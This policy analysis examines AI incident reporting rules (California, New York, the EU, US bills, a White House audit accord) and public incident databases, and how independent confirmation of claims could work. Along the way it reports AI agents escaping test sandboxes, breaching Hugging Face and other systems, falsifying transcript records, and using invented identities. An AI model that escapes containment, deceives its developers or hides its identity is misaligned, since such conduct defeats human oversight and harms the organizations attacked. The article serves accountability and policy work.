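The exclusion for evaluations in California's AI law applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to bring out the deception in question. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

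In mid-August, after Snow had spoken, METR's investigators learned that agents had falsified some of the records in about 7% of the transcripts. This might satisfy the deception part of the definition if the agents meant to mislead OpenAI, but it would not settle the question of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that nobody can tell whether such an incident is reportable until someone has investigated it, while a report is meant to give the authorities that information.

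OpenAI notified the EU's authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief that cites a European Commission recording. The Commission can confirm that it received the notice, but receiving it doesn't give the Commission first-hand knowledge of the intrusion. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One possible gap is that the Act's duties apply to models a company places on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage.

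OpenAI announced its role on July 21, the day after it and Hugging Face matched their records and before any of the reporting deadlines would have passed. Counting from July 20, those deadlines would have been July 23 in New York, July 25 under the European code and August 4 in California. A reporting law could have helped more in the following weeks, when OpenAI decided which records outsiders would see.

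### Where a second source could come from

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three authorities. It can ask for documents, test a model and appoint independent experts, so in principle it could read OpenAI's transcripts without accepting the limits that METR accepted. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation or oblige developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

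California's emergency services office depends much more on the information it receives. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a memo by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that the state would have to enforce the law through media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." The attorney general has opened a separate investigation into OpenAI, which may produce evidence that the state did not get through SB 53.

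Both states let members of the public report, so an affected organization could file its own account. However, each law requires the state office to review developers' reports and only allows it to review everyone else's. The form also includes a question about why the incident qualifies. Before July 20, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, so it could hardly have explained whether that model had deceived its developer.

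Under New York's law, if the state accepts a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, developers that follow the federal rule must send New York the same reports at the same time. A journalist could then truthfully write that both governments had received a report, but both copies would contain the same account from the developer.

If a reporting law covers enough incidents, the absence of a report can also be evidence that no incident occurred. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has had a certain kind of incident, and that developers obey the law 90% of the time. The absence of a report lowers the probability to about 2% if every incident of that kind is reportable, but only to 19% if one in ten is. KQED warned in July that silence from Meta, Google and others did not mean they had nothing to disclose, and Meta and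 Google both disclosed break-ins within two months.

The public can't draw even this conclusion, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. The yearly totals can't be used to check a particular incident, since officials must remove the names and combine the cases. A total of three could mean that three companies had separate incidents, or that all three used the same faulty vendor.

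Data breach laws require the organization that lost personal data to disclose the theft. KQED contrasts California's data breach law with the lack of any duty to tell the public about AI incidents. If the provider and the affected organization each had to file a dated report before they conferred, an authority could compare the reports, as OpenAI and Hugging Face privately compared their credentials and the host name.

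### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI, a research organization, argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports, independently investigates or learns from incidents like those of 2026. The public heard about the 2026 incidents from researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Mission Local cites another example, a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

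| GovAI's recommendation | What it would add to confirmation |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | More first accounts, including some that would otherwise stay private |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Reports on events like the Hugging Face intrusion and the break-ins during Irregular's tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | A second source with access to the developer's records |
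| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | A way for victims to learn whose model was involved |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Evidence that somebody can check months later |
| Try out legal safe harbors | Earlier and franker admissions |
| Require plans for repairs, and follow them up | A check on whether the company did what it promised |

Independent investigations matter most for confirming incidents, but they depend on data retention rules. An investigator with full legal powers can't read transcripts that a company deleted after 30 days. SB 53 requires developers to keep information for five years, but only what they redact from documents the law makes them publish.

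Better attribution would help affected organizations such as Hugging Face, whose first guesses about the model were wrong. An identifier that agents carry would work for well-behaved agents, but an agent that has escaped a test might remove it or use somebody else's account, much as Mythos 5 used invented identities.

Rules for developers of the largest models also leave a gap when nobody runs the model as a service. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting partly for this reason. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals used such a worm, the model's developer would have no record of the attack, so the first report would have to come from a victim or a security firm.

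### Bills before Congress

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The bill would have NIST set up a channel for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers to report "confirmed or suspected" incidents. NIST would link reports about the same event to a single identifier, review them, identify the causes and record suitable cases in a public database.

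The single identifier is the bill's most useful feature for judging confirmation. If a provider, a victim and a university each reported the same break-in, a reader could see that all three reports were about one event. But reporting would be voluntary, and this part of the bill neither gives NIST the power to demand logs nor defines "confirmed." The list of reporters also leaves out private individuals, such as the student who spotted Mythos 5's malicious code.

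The bill would require NIST to consult the developer or provider of an AI system before publishing information about a safety incident. This could catch mistakes, but the bill does not require NIST to consult the victim. The developer could soften the description, and readers would see only the final version. NIST could avoid this by publishing the developer's comments beside the entry.

A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further on outside checks. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reported that OpenAI backs the bill's provision for mandatory independent verification. OpenAI gave its support after the Hugging Face intrusion. The requirement would burden OpenAI itself, though it would also burden its competitors.

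### Auditors under the White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves."

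On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by January 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also did not commit to a date for publishing the auditors' findings.

The auditors' job is also unclear. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety." Stan's table of the commitments assigns monitoring to the internal team and lists the auditor separately. An auditor could corroborate an incident by reading agents' transcripts, but not by just checking that the company has written its policies.

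When a company chooses and pays its auditor, readers may learn of the auditor's work only through the company, as they learned of CrowdStrike's work after the Hugging Face intrusion only through OpenAI. The auditor's account would be much stronger evidence if the auditor could choose what to examine and publish its disagreements. The 2024 IAPS paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed that regulators approve the auditors, who could then help detect false reports.

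California twice considered making audits compulsory. According to Mission Local, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required them every year. Another California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits, starting only in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry had time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill became law.

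### Cost, secrecy and candor

Broader reporting would take up developers' time, and many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report all their security incidents. But the required report is short, with only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the incident, with regular reports for less urgent matters. That seems a reasonable answer to the concern about developers' time, though agency staff still have to read the reports.

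Secrecy is harder to resolve. Reports can contain trade secrets or explain how to repeat an attack, and companies will be more careful about what they write if competitors can read it. But a confidential report can't make the public more confident in a claim unless the authority comments publicly. A regulator could publish a short statement that it had examined the logs itself and found that a named model had entered a named company's systems. This would tell readers what the regulator had seen while revealing little about the model.

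Mandatory reporting can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its first three break-ins because it searched its old test records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, and nobody could have accused it of hiding anything. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered by a risk assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for assessments.

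A safe harbor, which protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports, is meant to help with this. It also makes an admission less risky for the company, and therefore slightly weaker as evidence. In the earlier example, a provider admitted a true incident half the time and a false one 2% of the time, so an admission raised the probability from 20% to 86%. Suppose a safe harbor raises those rates to 80% and 4%. An admission would then raise the probability to only 83%, but silence would lower it to 5%, compared with 11% before, so the authority would learn more overall.

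The protection should not extend to false statements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A law could combine the two by requiring reports of serious incidents, penalizing lies in them, and giving lighter treatment to a company that voluntarily reports a near miss.

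### How public databases admit and group reports

The AI Incident Database accepts links to public accounts from anyone. Its editors decide whether the event fits their definition, which requires only an alleged harm or near harm. They group articles about the same event under one incident number. The database is meant to give the industry a shared record of past mistakes, so that companies stop repeating them. Accepting unproven allegations suits that purpose, because a warning is useful even before anyone has confirmed it.

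The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to collect news articles and group those that seem to describe the same event. AI then summarizes the event and explains why it counts as an incident or a hazard (something that could lead to harm). The entries carry a notice that this text is AI-generated and should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

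Both collections depend mostly on the press. The Georgetown University research center CSET (2025) found that the few independent databases relied primarily on news and other public reports. An earlier CSET paper treated reports by the public, journalists and watchdogs as a separate channel, and found only two organizations actively collecting AI incidents through it. Neither kind of collection normally has access to a company's logs.

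The number of articles attached to an incident, such as the 34 for Anthropic's espionage case, therefore measures attention. For a figure such as the number of victims, statisticians can express the problem as an effective number of sources. If there are n articles and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

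independent articles. With 34 articles and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 1.1. Even with a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.9. The correlations are invented, but articles that copy a number from one press release will have a correlation close to 1.

### Three overlapping OECD entries

Three entries from the summer of 2026 show what can go wrong when software groups and summarizes such reports.

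| Entry | Its description | The companies' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| July 20: OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* | An autonomous agent breached Hugging Face; no developer named | OpenAI said on July 21 that the agents were its own |
| August 10: OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot "autonomously escaped" their tests, and breached Hugging Face and other services | OpenAI's agents did escape their test before attacking Hugging Face; Anthropic and Meta said that misconfigured tests had left their models online |
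| September 1: OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* | Misconfigured tests let Claude models enter three organizations' systems | Matches Anthropic's account in July; on September 9 Anthropic added a fourth incident and put more of the blame on the model |

The July entry was accurate when it appeared, because nobody had yet identified the agent's developer. The August entry covers the same intrusion, so someone counting entries would find two breaches of Hugging Face, one by an unknown agent and one by OpenAI's agent.

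The August and September entries also appear to overlap on Anthropic's incidents. The August entry's "escaped" suggests that Claude defeated a barrier, while the September entry's "misconfigured" suggests that the barrier was missing. Anthropic's account of how Claude reached the internet supports "misconfigured". A researcher who searched the monitor for escapes would still count Anthropic's cases, and one who searched for faulty test setups might miss them under the August heading. The monitor also has an entry on security-testing failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so some of these incidents may appear three times.

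The September entry lists the test environment as the only cause and gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection," although the models were attacking computers. Such errors are easy to make when the only input is a few news articles. The monitor can still help researchers find incidents, provided they read the companies' own reports before counting or classifying them.

Few studies have examined the quality of these databases. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Kevin Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 of the database's incidents and concluded that uncertainty about causes, harm and technical details was unavoidable. Wang and colleagues, who found wrong details in 30% of records, checked a different collection. No published study appears to have measured how many of the articles attached to each incident go back to the same original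 statement. Researchers could do this by sampling incidents and tracing every article to its earliest source.

### What a record would need to show independence

Existing forms mostly describe the event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, including who submits reports, whether they can stay anonymous and what happens afterward. These help with designing a system, but they do not show whether two statements about one incident rest on the same evidence. A database could add the following fields for each statement it records:

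- **Part of the claim:** that something happened, that an AI did it, whose model it was, how far it acted alone, or how much harm followed.
- **Who confirmed it:** the organization that examined the evidence, and not the outlet that quoted it.
- **Evidence:** its own logs, someone else's logs, a test it ran, or a briefing.
- **Dates:** when it gathered the evidence, first spoke to the other organizations, and published.
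- **Ties:** payment, ownership, a shared vendor, a right to review the text, or agreed wording.
- **Disagreement:** what it disputed or was unable to check.

The British institute's incident shows how a few of these fields would look when filled in.

| Part of the claim | Who confirmed it | Evidence | Tie to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed code was malicious | Demir, the student | He ran the code in isolation | None known when he posted his warning |
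| The accounts broke GitHub's rules | GitHub | Its own account records | AISI had contacted it |
| Mythos 5 operated the accounts | AISI | Transcripts of its test | It ran the test |
| Mythos 5 operated the accounts | Anthropic | The same transcripts | It developed the model and discussed its findings with AISI |

A reader can see that two organizations support the claim about Mythos 5 but share one set of transcripts. An article count or a label such as "confirmed by four parties" would not show this.

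Filling in the fields takes work, and volunteer editors will often have to write "not stated." That entry is still useful, because a company or a journalist can see from it what to ask next. Some ties are confidential. Irregular, for example, could not freely name its customers, but it could have let a database record that several laboratories shared one unnamed vendor. Language models could fill in a first draft, but an editor should check each field against the original statement, since a summary drawn from news articles would reintroduce the errors that the fields are meant to expose.
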